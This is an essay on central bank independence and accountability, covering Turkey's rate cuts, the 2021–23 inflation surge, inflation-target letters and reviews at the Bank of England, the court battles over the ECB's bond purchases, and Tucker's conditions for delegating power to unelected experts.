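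Economic growth also picked up for a while. Drechsel did not find this in the United States, but his output estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small gain. A temporary gain would explain why governments keep interfering, since an election may come before the higher inflation.

Turkey is the most extreme recent case. Its law let the central bank choose its own instruments, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could replace the governor by decree, and he believed that high interest rates cause inflation. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the interest rate at 24%. The table shows the latest inflation figure at the start and end of each of the next four governors' terms.

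| Governor | In office | Interest rate (%) | Annual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 24 to 10.25 | 16 to 12 |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 10.25 to 19 | 12 to 16 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 19 to 8.5 | 16 to 40, after a peak of 85.5 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 to February 2024 | 8.5 to 45 | 40 to 65 |

Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal two days after the central bank raised its interest rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor, Kavcıoğlu, began cutting rates in September 2021, when inflation was almost 20%. The lira lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar that year, which made imports much more expensive. Inflation had reached 36% by December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. It peaked in October 2022, the same month that euro area inflation peaked at 10.6%. Energy prices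 therefore can't explain most of Turkey's inflation.

Inflation fell under Uysal, who cut rates, and rose under Erkan, who raised them steeply after Erdoğan had won re-election and changed policy. Interest rates affect inflation with a delay, so inflation during a governor's term is a poor guide to how well that governor did.

Turkey's experience supports insulating central banks from politics, but not quite for Barro and Gordon's reason. The government in their model knows that it is causing inflation, whereas Erdoğan thought he was reducing it. Governors with secure jobs could have protected the country from his theory of interest rates, but only if they didn't believe it themselves.

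### The inflation of 2021–23

Independent central bankers made a serious mistake in 2021, when many judged that the rise in prices after the pandemic would soon pass. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when US inflation was about 8%. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the US that June and at 11.1% in Britain that October. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the episode as the largest and most persistent outbreak of inflation in half a century.

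Inflation then fell quickly, to 3% in the United States by June 2023, 2.4% in the euro area by that November, and back to 2% in Britain in May 2024. US unemployment stayed at around 4% or below throughout, whereas it had reached 10.8% in 1982, when the Federal Reserve was bringing down the inflation of the 1970s.

Defenders of independence attribute the difference to trust in the central bank. If people trust it to return inflation to 2%, they don't demand wage rises to match a temporary jump in prices. The IMF's *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024) cites research in which central banks with high independence scores did better at keeping people's expectations in check. But that research uses data from 2007 to 2021, which end before most of the surge. Energy prices and supply problems also eased, which would have lowered inflation under any central bank.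 Stracca found that reliance on imports from Russia, probably gas, was one of the main reasons some advanced economies had more inflation than others in 2022.

Rogoff drew a different lesson in *Central Banks' New-Old Inflationary Bias* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), arguing that a forecasting error was too convenient an excuse and that most central banks are less independent than people believe. He may be right, but he needs evidence of political pressure besides the inflation figures. If high inflation alone showed that a central bank wasn't independent, no amount of inflation could count against independence. A bad forecast by experts well insulated from politics explains the slow start at least as well.

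### The sceptics and the dislike of inflation

The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* summarises a study that concluded legal independence does little to predict price stability. Its main example is the Bank of Japan, which kept prices stable before the 1990s although it was legally one of the least independent central banks in the world. The study's explanation is that the bank had far more freedom in practice than in law, while the Federal Reserve had less. According to the study, price stability depends on the priority a society gives it, so governments should concentrate on making central banks transparent and accountable.

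Bernd Hayo made a similar case in *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (1998), using European opinion surveys. Where the public strongly dislikes inflation, politicians have reason to keep it low and to make the central bank independent. Germany is the usual example, because of its hyperinflation in 1923. If Hayo is right, Alesina and Summers's comparison could look the same even if legal independence had no effect on inflation. Posen's argument about the financial sector, which also dislikes inflation, raises the same problem.

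This objection is strong against comparisons of laws between countries but weaker against the studies of interference. A nation's attitude to inflation seldom changes in the month when a president dismisses a governor, yet Bolhuis and colleagues found that interest rates and inflation moved after such dismissals. The Japanese example doesn't weaken the case for independence in practice, since the sceptics say the Bank of Japan had that independence.

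The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that a law can provide that independence. Ioannidou and colleagues found that political appointments became more common after reforms, and that these appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. There is fairly good evidence that inflation rises when politicians take control of the central bank, but much weaker evidence that a law stops them from doing so.

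## How central bankers are held to account

The barriers that stop ministers from interfering with interest rates also protect a central banker who is careless or ignores the mandate. The usual safeguard is accountability, a word people often use for any kind of openness. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the European Union, defines it more narrowly. An official has to tell a forum, such as a parliament or an auditor, what she did and justify it. The forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences.

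By this definition, a central bank that published everything and answered to nobody would be transparent but not accountable. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't count either, because nobody has to answer for anything yet. Bovens required only that consequences be possible, and he included informal ones, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He also included a forum's power to block or amend a decision. Almost any official who attends a public hearing would count as accountable under this test. A more useful question is what a central bank's overseers could do to someone who had performed badly.

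### New Zealand's contract with its governor

Before 1989, New Zealand's law made the governor of the central bank very hard to dismiss, but he ran monetary policy largely as the minister directed. The 1989 Act nearly reversed this, according to Croaking Cassandra's *Time for Parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015). Parliament gave all the bank's powers to the governor personally and required him to conduct monetary policy under a public agreement with the minister. The governor, Don Brash, and the minister signed the first agreement in March 1990, and the government published it in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). It committed Brash to reducing inflation to between 0 and 2% by the end of 1992.

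The design met every part of Bovens's definition. Brash had to publish a statement every six months explaining his policy. The bank's non-executive directors monitored his performance for the minister, and members of Parliament questioned him. The minister could have him dismissed for inadequate performance in meeting the target. Giving the powers to one person also dealt with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people have a part in a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame.

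In 1995 and 1996, underlying inflation, a measure that left out some one-off price changes, rose slightly above 2%. The directors did not recommend dismissing Brash, and he stayed in office until 2002. Instead, after the 1996 election, Brash and a new coalition government widened the target range to 0 to 3%, which would have covered the misses. Earlier, another new government had replaced the first agreement within a year, as the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991) records, and had given Brash an extra year to reach the target. A third new government signed its own version in December 1999 (Scoop, *Policy Targets Agreement*).

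The threat of dismissal may still have helped keep the misses so small. But the directors had to decide whether the governor was at fault, and the agreement excused him for the direct effects of shocks such as a jump in oil prices or a new sales tax. Walsh's rule for firing a governor needs no such judgement, but in practice somebody had to decide whether a governor with a good record deserved to lose his job over a few tenths of a percentage point.

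### Letters, votes and hearings

British reformers studied the New Zealand law closely in the 1990s, according to *Legislating for independence*, an article in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. But they did not copy its most distinctive sanction, dismissal for missing the inflation target. The Bank of England Act 1998 allows a member of the Monetary Policy Committee to be removed for other reasons, such as long absence or unfitness.

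The Bank announces eight interest rate decisions a year, with minutes that show how each member of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) voted, and publishes a long report every quarter. Naming the voters is another way to avoid the problem of many hands, because a member of Parliament can ask a particular person to defend a particular vote. The House of Commons Treasury Committee does this at regular hearings. It also questions each new MPC member, but it cannot veto the appointment. In 2000 it opposed the economist Christopher Allsopp, and the Chancellor appointed him anyway.

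The best-known procedure is the open letter. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write to the Chancellor, and must write again after three months if it is still that far away. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* requires the Governor to explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and how long it should take to return. The Governor must also explain the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. This partly makes up for nobody setting λ for the committee, since members at least have to describe how they weighed the two.

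In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be far enough from target to require a letter to the Chancellor perhaps 40 to 60% of the time. The first letter came only after ten years, according to Bank evidence described in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Letters have since become routine. Bailey (2025) wrote one in December 2025, when inflation was 3.2%, and the Bank of England (2026) sent another on 30 April 2026, when it was 3.3%. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), has the same date, so the Treasury almost certainly began preparing it before the Bank's explanation was published. Governor and Chancellor exchanged letters again in September 2026. The rules require the Governor to explain himself but set no penalty for a poor explanation.

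In the United States, the chair of the Federal Reserve must appear before committees of the House and Senate twice a year and submit a written report. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each rate decision and full transcripts after about five years. Congress can respond to poor performance by changing the law, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a chair for another term. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took away some of the Federal Reserve's discretion through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending programmes and barred the Federal Reserve from designing one to rescue a single firm.

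The European Central Bank faces the weakest consequences. Its president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament about four times a year, in the Monetary Dialogue, and presents an annual report. The Parliament can criticise the bank in a resolution, but it can't dismiss anyone or amend the mandate. It gives an opinion on appointments to the bank's Executive Board, but the governments that make them don't have to follow it. Board members serve a single term of eight years, so nobody can threaten to withhold a second. The Court of Justice can annul decisions that exceed the bank's powers, but would not do so merely because inflation was too high. Under Bovens's definition, the bank is accountable to the Parliament only if the embarrassment of being criticised counts as a consequence.

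| Central bank | Main disclosures | Who can demand an explanation | Possible consequences of poor performance | Public override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand (1989 Act) | Targets agreement, six-monthly statements | Minister, the bank's directors, Parliament | Dismissal of the governor | Yes |
| Bank of England | Named votes, minutes, quarterly reports, open letters | Chancellor, committees of both Houses | No second term for some members, a narrower remit | Yes |
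| US Federal Reserve | Minutes, reports to Congress, delayed transcripts | House and Senate committees | No second term for the chair, new legislation | No |
| European Central Bank | Annual report, meeting accounts without named votes | European Parliament | None that the Parliament can impose | No |

### Who answered for the inflation of 2021–23

All these procedures were in use during the inflation that followed the pandemic. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, wrote a series of letters, and his counterparts in Washington and Frankfurt attended their hearings. Two reviews in Britain went beyond these procedures.

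In *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee supported independence but concluded that the Bank had made errors and had relied too much on inadequate forecasting models. These models seldom predicted anything except inflation returning to the 2% target. The committee also thought that the Bank's policymakers had too little variety of opinion, and that the Treasury's role in appointments contributed to this. Three of the four deputy governors had worked at the Treasury. In an August 2023 survey, people dissatisfied with how the Bank was controlling inflation outnumbered those satisfied by 21 percentage points, the worst result in the survey's history.

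The committee warned of a "democratic deficit" because the Bank's responsibilities had grown and Parliament's scrutiny had not kept up. It recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years, but not individual policy decisions. The Bank has an Independent Evaluation Office, but it is inside the Bank and uses Bank staff, and one witness compared its work to the Bank marking its own homework. Another witness, the journalist Martin Wolf, feared that continuous assessment by an outside official body would create confusion. A review every five years would avoid most of that confusion, but it might come long after the people responsible had left.

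The Bank denied that it had been too slow, according to Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation 'Errors'*. But its board, the Court of Directors, had already asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) draws on about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank, and Bernanke sat in on the meetings where the committee made its November 2023 decision. He compared the Bank's forecasts with those of six other central banks and found that all had become much less accurate, to a similar degree. He concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable" given the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

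He criticised the Bank's methods more strongly. Some important software was out of date, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff tended to adjust the previous forecast slightly instead of asking whether the economy had changed, and they used their own judgement to cover up problems with the models. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations, and in January 2026 it published its first report evaluating its forecasts.

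Neither review fully assesses the interest rate decisions. The Bank itself commissioned Bernanke's review, which was about forecasting. The Lords committee criticised policy more directly, but it had no power over anyone at the Bank. Its members included a former Governor, Mervyn King, and overseers who understand monetary policy well enough to judge it have often practised it themselves.

None of the three central banks' rate-setters lost office over the inflation. Bailey was still Governor of the Bank of England in 2026. In May 2022, with US inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as chair of the Federal Reserve by 80 votes to 19. The banks also kept their power to set rates. In November 2023 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, said the government was "fully committed" to the Monetary Policy Committee's independence (Gulliver-Needham, *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms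 commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target*). A later Chancellor, John Healey, kept the 2% inflation target in 2026 (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*).

The consequences were heavier elsewhere. Philip Lowe, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in 2021 that interest rates were unlikely to rise until 2024, but he began raising them in May 2022. The government did not extend his term when it ended in 2023, although his two predecessors had each received three-year extensions. It did not present this as a punishment. New Zealand's government removed the central bank's employment goal, arguing that the bank should concentrate on inflation.

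In September 2026, the Commons Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) opened an inquiry into the whole framework. The committee noted that inflation had averaged 2.5% since independence, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years, but had been above target for most of the last five years. The Bank of England replied that the essential principles should stay and that ministers and Parliament should decide the framework.

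If Bernanke was right that most forecasters made the same mistakes, it is reasonable that nobody lost a job. But a body that compares itself only with its peers can excuse any mistake they all make. The Lords committee had identified shared assumptions among central bankers as part of the problem, so similar errors abroad don't show that these were unavoidable.

### How a measurable target helps

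A numerical target helps most with disclosure. The Office for National Statistics, not the Bank of England, publishes the inflation figure, so anyone can see without asking the Bank that inflation of 3.3% is more than a percentage point above the 2% target.

The target also makes a justification harder to avoid. It determines when the Governor must write a letter and what he has to explain, and one economist told the Lords committee that the 2% figure "helps anchor the discussions and the scrutiny". Croaking Cassandra's *The Governor on banking and deposit insurance* points out that New Zealand's central bank had a figure to aim for in monetary policy but nothing similar for its extensive powers over commercial banks. Adrian Orr, then governor, wanted a more quantified statement of what Parliament expected from him as a regulator.

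The inflation target does less to settle what the consequences of missing it should be. It gives central bankers fair warning of the standard they have to meet, which makes an arbitrary punishment harder to defend. But inflation can miss the target because of a war, a bad decision, or decisions made by a predecessor, and the figure doesn't show which. Bernanke had to compare forecasts across central banks to form even a rough view of how much of the forecast error was the Bank of England's own. Anyone who wanted to dismiss a central banker for poor performance would need a similar investigation, and would still have to make a judgement afterwards.

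### Sanctions and the power to override

Stronger sanctions would give overseers more power over a bad central banker, but they could also make a good one behave worse. In the earlier example, a shock forces a choice between 4% inflation and a recession with 3% inflation, and a society whose λ is 1 prefers the higher inflation. A governor who will lose her job if inflation exceeds 3% has a strong reason to choose the recession.

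A minister could avoid this by deciding case by case whether the governor was at fault. But that would give the governor a reason to please the minister, especially before an election, which is the pressure that insulation should keep out. The Lords committee wrote that the government cannot challenge the Bank's decisions without compromising the Bank's independence. It wanted Parliament to scrutinise the Bank instead, which is safer mainly because Parliament has less power to punish anyone.

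One way to hold central bankers to account is to let the government publicly override their decisions but leave them in office. Canada adopted this approach after a dispute in which James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, resigned in 1961. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted that the government must have the last word, but wanted it to use that power openly. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to give the bank a written directive on monetary policy, which the minister must publish, but no minister has issued one.

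Britain's emergency power suspends the division between goals and instruments, whereas the power in New Zealand's 1989 Act preserved it. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy by public order if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must consult the Governor first, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. New Zealand's Act let the government replace price stability with another goal for up to a year, also by public order. The governor would then have had to pursue the new goal, but ministers still could not choose the interest rate.

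Neither government ever used its power. The Treasury also never used its older power, dating from 1946, to direct the Bank of England, although it controlled interest rates for most of the next fifty years. A private threat to use such a power can be enough. A former director of the Bank reminded colleagues in the *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2024) that the Bank "was not and is not completely independent" of the government.

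A public override preserves much of both insulation and democratic control. Voters know who made the decision, so a government that forces rates down will find it harder to blame the central bank for the inflation that follows. But the override protects insulation only if ministers have no easier way to get what they want. President Erdoğan did not need one in Turkey, because he could replace the governor by decree. An override also works better against a decision that ministers dislike now than against one that turned out badly two years ago. To order higher interest rates in 2021, the British government would have had to recognise the Bank of England's mistake before the Bank did and be willing to make mortgages more expensive.

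## Where a mandate leaves political choices to the experts

The case for letting experts set interest rates usually assumes that politicians have already made the political choices and left only technical ones. A mandate can still leave political choices to the experts in three ways. Its terms may be impossible to apply until someone puts a number on them, its goals may conflict, or the tools for reaching a goal may have large effects on other things voters care about.

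The European Central Bank (ECB) had to choose its own numerical definition of price stability, and from 2003 it aimed for inflation below, but close to, 2%. At 2% inflation, a fixed pension loses about a third of its buying power in twenty years, while at 1% it loses less than a fifth. But a higher target normally leaves more room to cut interest rates in a recession, which protects jobs. Economists can estimate both effects, but they aren't trained to decide how much of a pensioner's income a job is worth.

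The most familiar conflict between goals is between controlling inflation and supporting output, where λ in the earlier model sets the relative weight. Price stability can also conflict with the safety of banks, because a rise in interest rates lowers the value of the bonds that banks own. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed in March 2023 after heavy losses of this kind. The Federal Reserve raised its rate again less than two weeks later, and kept other banks supplied with cash through a new programme that lent against their bonds at face value. The programme made the conflict easier to manage, but Congress had not said how much inflation the Federal Reserve should tolerate to protect banks if the programme failed.

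Side effects have caused the longest legal fight, over the ECB's purchases of government bonds.

### Three rulings on the European Central Bank's bond purchases

In 2012, investors feared that some countries would leave the euro and charged their governments much higher interest. Banks in those countries also had to pay more for funds, so the ECB's low interest rate did little for borrowers there. That September the ECB announced that it could buy these governments' bonds, without a preset limit, provided the governments met the conditions of a European rescue programme. It had bought none by 2015, and said the announcement alone had been enough.

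Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and several groups of citizens argued that helping governments to borrow was economic policy, which the treaties leave to member states. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled for the ECB in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015). It held that whether a measure counts as monetary policy depends mainly on its objective. If the euro area's rescue fund bought the same bonds, that could be economic policy, because the fund's purpose was to keep the euro area stable, whereas the ECB's was to make its interest rate effective throughout the euro area.

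A test based on purpose relies heavily on the central bank's own account of what it is doing, so the court required the ECB to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and to give adequate reasons. The purchases also had to suit their objective and not go manifestly beyond what was needed to achieve it. But the judges gave the ECB broad discretion because experts often disagree about monetary policy, and they did not treat disagreement with its analysis as proof of an error.

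The second case concerned much larger purchases. By March 2015, inflation was too low, interest rates were already as low as the ECB thought they could go, and it was already buying private assets. That month it started the Public Sector Purchase Programme, which held about €2.1 trillion of bonds by November 2019. The Court of Justice approved the programme in the *Weiss* judgment, which it summarised in *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018). The court found no manifest error in the ECB's analysis or in its definition of price stability. It also rejected the idea that the ECB must avoid foreseeable side effects, because any measure strong enough to move inflation affects the rest of the economy.

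The Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow this ruling. As it explained in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), it wanted the ECB to identify the programme's economic effects and weigh them against the expected benefit for inflation. It listed several of these effects:

- Governments could borrow on much better terms.
- Banks could pass risky government bonds to the central banks.
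- Savers lost income.
- Tenants, property owners and shareholders felt the effects too.
- Firms that were no longer viable could stay in business.

The two courts disagreed about what the ECB had done as well as about the law. The Court of Justice thought it clear that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, and pointed to its attention to possible losses. The German judges found no sign of this in the ECB's decisions, where the bank said only that inflation was below target and that no milder method was available. They objected that a court which looks only for "manifest" errors lets the ECB expand its own powers. They held that the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that the purchases were proportionate. They did not find that the purchases were disproportionate or that they amounted to illegal financing of governments.

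The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it ordered the German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to press for a proper assessment. If the ECB did not provide one within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part. Three days later, the Court of Justice replied that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*.

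The ECB's Governing Council discussed proportionality at its next meeting, in June 2020. The ECB's published account answers several of the German court's points, arguing that easier credit would help viable businesses keep their workers, that saving jobs mattered most for household incomes, and that the programmes had safeguards against governments' borrowing needs dictating monetary policy. *What remains of the "right to democracy"?*, by the German campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille, complains that this was a list of arguments with no quantitative comparison. The account looks thin by that standard. But a quantitative comparison would need a weight for each effect, such as how much a saver's lost interest matters next to a worker's job, and neither the treaties nor the German judges had supplied any.

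The Bundestag settled the matter in practice on 2 July 2020, when a broad majority declared the ECB's assessment good enough. Members had been able to read further ECB documents, some classified, in the parliament's secret records office. Two sets of complainants went back to court, one asking to see the documents. The court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021) explains that the court dismissed both applications. The court gave the government and the Bundestag wide latitude in judging the ECB's reasons and did not decide whether the assessment was adequate in every respect.

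The European Commission had meanwhile started proceedings against Germany over the 2020 judgment. In its *December infringements package* (2021), the Commission announced that it was closing the case because Germany had formally accepted the primacy of EU law and the final authority of the Court of Justice. The German government also promised to use all available means to prevent another such judgment, though it has no power to tell its constitutional court how to rule.

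The purchases continued throughout. The 2020 judgment led the ECB to explain itself more fully and gave elected politicians a reason to debate the side effects. But the politicians held that debate five years after the programme began and approved it within two months of the judgment, relying partly on material that voters could not read.

### Who gains when a central bank buys bonds

A central bank buys bonds with newly created money. The extra demand raises bond prices, which lowers the rate of return for later buyers. For example, a bond that pays €2 a year for ten years and then returns €100 is worth €100 if investors require a 2% return. If the purchases lower that return to 1%, the price rises to about €109.50, and anyone who already owned the bond gains about 9.5%.

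Investors who have sold their bonds look for something else to buy, which pushes up the prices of shares and property. Richer households own most of these assets and gain most. The Bank of England has described this as part of how the policy works, since people tend to spend more when their assets are worth more. Lastra adds that when a central bank holds down the return on government bonds, the government can run a larger deficit at lower cost. Adair Turner, a former financial regulator, described this effect to the House of Lords as "lubricating a fiscal expansion".

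Central bank bond purchases can save governments a lot of money. In 2019, ECB economists estimated that the ECB's purchases had lowered ten-year government borrowing rates in the biggest euro countries by roughly one percentage point. At that reduction, a government that borrows €100 billion for ten years would save about €1 billion a year. But the public may bear a loss later if interest rates rise, because the central bank can end up paying more on the money it created than it earns on its bonds. In Britain, the Treasury has agreed to cover any such loss on the Bank of England's purchases, which peaked at about 40% of a year's national output.

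The effect on inequality depends on how one measures it. Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates, economists at the Bank of England, estimated in 2018 that all the monetary easing in Britain from 2008 to 2014, including interest rate cuts, raised the wealth of the richest tenth of households by about £350,000 per household and that of the poorest tenth by about £3,000. The gains were fairly similar as a percentage of each group's existing wealth, so standard measures of inequality hardly changed. In the euro area, Michele Lenza and Jiri Slacalek (2018) found that asset purchases reduced income inequality, because many of the people who found work as a result had low incomes. They found a negligible effect on a standard measure of wealth inequality.

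These results weaken the claim that asset purchases mainly benefit the rich at everyone else's expense. They come from economists at the central banks that made the purchases, although critics can check the methods. They also don't settle whether cash gains or percentage gains matter more, and a voter worried about who can afford a house in London may reasonably focus on cash gains. If a finance minister had proposed a tax cut with the same pattern of gains, parliament would have debated and voted on it.

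### Bank supervision, financial stability and climate

After the financial crisis of 2008, many central banks also gained wider duties to supervise banks and protect the financial system. Supervisors examine individual banks and can require them to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University, argued that the theory of independence had not caught up with these duties. Governments face a familiar temptation to relax standards for more lending and growth now and leave a later government to deal with the crisis. But Bailey called the delegation of financial stability a "less robust contract" than that of monetary policy.

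Financial stability has no single numerical target. It means the absence of a crisis, so success, as Bailey observed, comes "when nothing happens". Ten years without a crisis could mean that supervisors did well, were needlessly strict or were lucky. Their decisions also affect particular firms and sectors more clearly than interest rates do, so they attract much more direct lobbying. Bailey said that pressure is most forceful when supervisors regulate individual firms, and that it grows as memories of the last crisis fade, just when banks should be building up their defences.

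Bailey suggested treating both duties as protecting the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would ensure that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. This explains well why central banks regulate banks more strictly than investment funds, whose investors expect to take losses. It gives much less guidance on how strict that regulation should be. Requiring more capital makes depositors less likely to doubt the value of their deposits, but it may also make loans more expensive, and somebody still has to decide how rare bank failures should be. Bailey left open whether the idea covers everything that financial stability requires.

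In *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, Christina Skinner, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that the Federal Reserve should set interest rates independently but denies that this justifies independent supervision. She argues that supervisors exercise coercive power because they can fine a bank or ban a banker from the industry. No law defines what they mean by "safety and soundness", and much of their policy follows standards that regulators from many countries negotiate in private. One official, the vice chair for supervision, sets the agenda, whereas a committee of twelve votes on interest rates. Skinner regards supervision as a form of executive power that the US constitution places under the president's control.

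She also argues that monetary policy needs insulation because it is often unpopular, while the Federal Reserve's supervision has tended to follow each president's agenda. Supervisors focused on risks to the whole financial system under Barack Obama, lighter regulation under Donald Trump and climate risk under Joe Biden. The Federal Reserve then left an international network of central banks working on climate in January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. If supervisors follow the president this closely, their formal independence has produced little of the stability that might justify it. But the same pattern also weakens the argument that supervision has escaped political control.

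Skinner's point about coercion can also support insulation. A president who directed bank supervisors could go easy on a bank whose owners were donors and order an investigation of one whose owners were critics, and a vague legal standard would make either hard to prove. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that independent supervision lets the public trust that politics plays no part. A vague mandate is therefore a reason for the firmer protection Bailey wants as well as for the political control Skinner wants. Under either arrangement, public standards, published reasons and appeals to a court would reduce the risk of abuse. The same choice between insulation and political control would arise for a board that approved AI systems, because it would rule on particular companies' products much as a supervisor rules on particular banks.

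Central banks have acquired climate duties in different ways. In 2021 the Chancellor added the transition to a low-carbon economy to the Bank of England's remit, so British voters could hold a minister responsible for that decision. The Bank then adjusted its holdings of company bonds to favour firms that were cutting emissions. The ECB made a similar change in 2022, based on its own interpretation of its duty to support the EU's general economic policies. Those policies also cover employment, growth and much else, so the ECB had to choose which of them to support and how.

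### Why no legislature can write a complete mandate

Central bankers can fairly reply that any mandate will leave gaps. Legislators in the 1990s could not have specified the right response to a pandemic or to interest rates already at zero. A law that allowed only the tools they knew about might have left the ECB with no way to stop prices from falling. The ECB also could not have promised to avoid distributional effects, because even an ordinary rate cut helps borrowers and hurts savers.

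In his speech *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Bailey (2026) concedes that monetary and financial stability policies have distributional effects. He responds that their purpose is to provide stable money, which benefits everyone, and that Parliament sets the Bank of England's objectives and powers and can change them. Stable money is a good reason to have such policies, but it doesn't settle who should bear the costs when several policies would achieve it.

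The power to amend the mandate is a stronger defence in Britain than in the euro area, where the treaty is very hard to change. Amendment also does little to reverse decisions already made. The German judges warned that the longer the ECB's purchases went on, the harder it would be to end and reverse them without endangering the monetary union. A parliament that disapproved in 2020 could have changed the rules for the next programme, but it could not easily have reversed €2 trillion of purchases.

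Elected politicians can also have a say before experts make a decision with unusually large side effects. Because the Treasury covered losses on the Bank of England's bond purchases, the Bank needed the Chancellor's agreement to raise the limit on their total size. The Monetary Policy Committee decided how much to buy within that limit, which successive Chancellors raised to £895 billion. This made the Chancellor responsible for the public money at risk without letting him set the interest rate. But a minister who wants cheap borrowing has little reason to refuse, so the arrangement guards better against a central bank that acts alone than against one that is too willing to please the government.

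## Whether delegation to unelected experts is democratically legitimate

Because the Chancellor had to approve the size of the Bank of England's bond purchases, voters had an elected politician to blame for them. No elected politician approves an ordinary rise in interest rates, although it can cost people their jobs. Defenders of central bank independence reply that politicians approved the whole arrangement in advance. Their argument makes four claims:

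- Elected representatives chose the goal.
- Pursuing it takes skill but no new choices about values.
- Overseers can judge how well the experts have done.
- The legislature can take the power back.

If all four are true, the legislature has delegated its power for a purpose that voters authorised, and it can tell when to take that power back. If the second is false, experts are making political choices that nobody authorised.

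"Legitimate" can mean that people accept an institution, but philosophers usually mean that it has a right to act. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls a state's commands legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. On this definition, the popularity of an interest rate change does not determine whether it is legitimate.

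### Tucker's conditions for delegating

*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) gives the most detailed version of the defence. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejects the most common reason for delegating, which is that central bankers know more than ministers. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. Britain did roughly this in the mid-1990s, when the Treasury published the minutes of the Chancellor's monthly meetings with the Governor. In May 1995 the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, rejected the Governor's advice to raise interest rates, and the public could read about it a few weeks later. Tucker argues that the best reason to go further and insulate the experts is that governments have trouble keeping promises.

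Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his principles. They allow a legislature to insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. The public's preferences are reasonably stable, and the goal concerns a major cost to society.
3. Governments find it hard to commit credibly to a settled policy.
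4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can check.
5. The agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, or choices that shift political power.
6. The legislature's committees can oversee the agency's work and, separately, judge whether the arrangement itself is working.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

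Setting a short-term interest rate to meet an inflation target does fairly well on this list. Large bond purchases do worse, because economists understand their effects less well and the purchases mostly enrich people who already own assets. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition and their objectives are usually vague. He also thinks Congress delegated too much to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that protects borrowers and largely sets its own budget. Americans disagree sharply about how strict the bureau should be, and its policy changed abruptly when the president's budget director took over as acting head after the 2016 election.

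Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the commitment argument loses its force when inflation is too low. Tucker answered that elected politicians would have struggled to provide enough stimulus after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and because people would not have trusted politicians not to inflate away the government's debt. This answer is reasonable, but it replaces a precise theory about surprise inflation with a much broader claim about what politicians find difficult.

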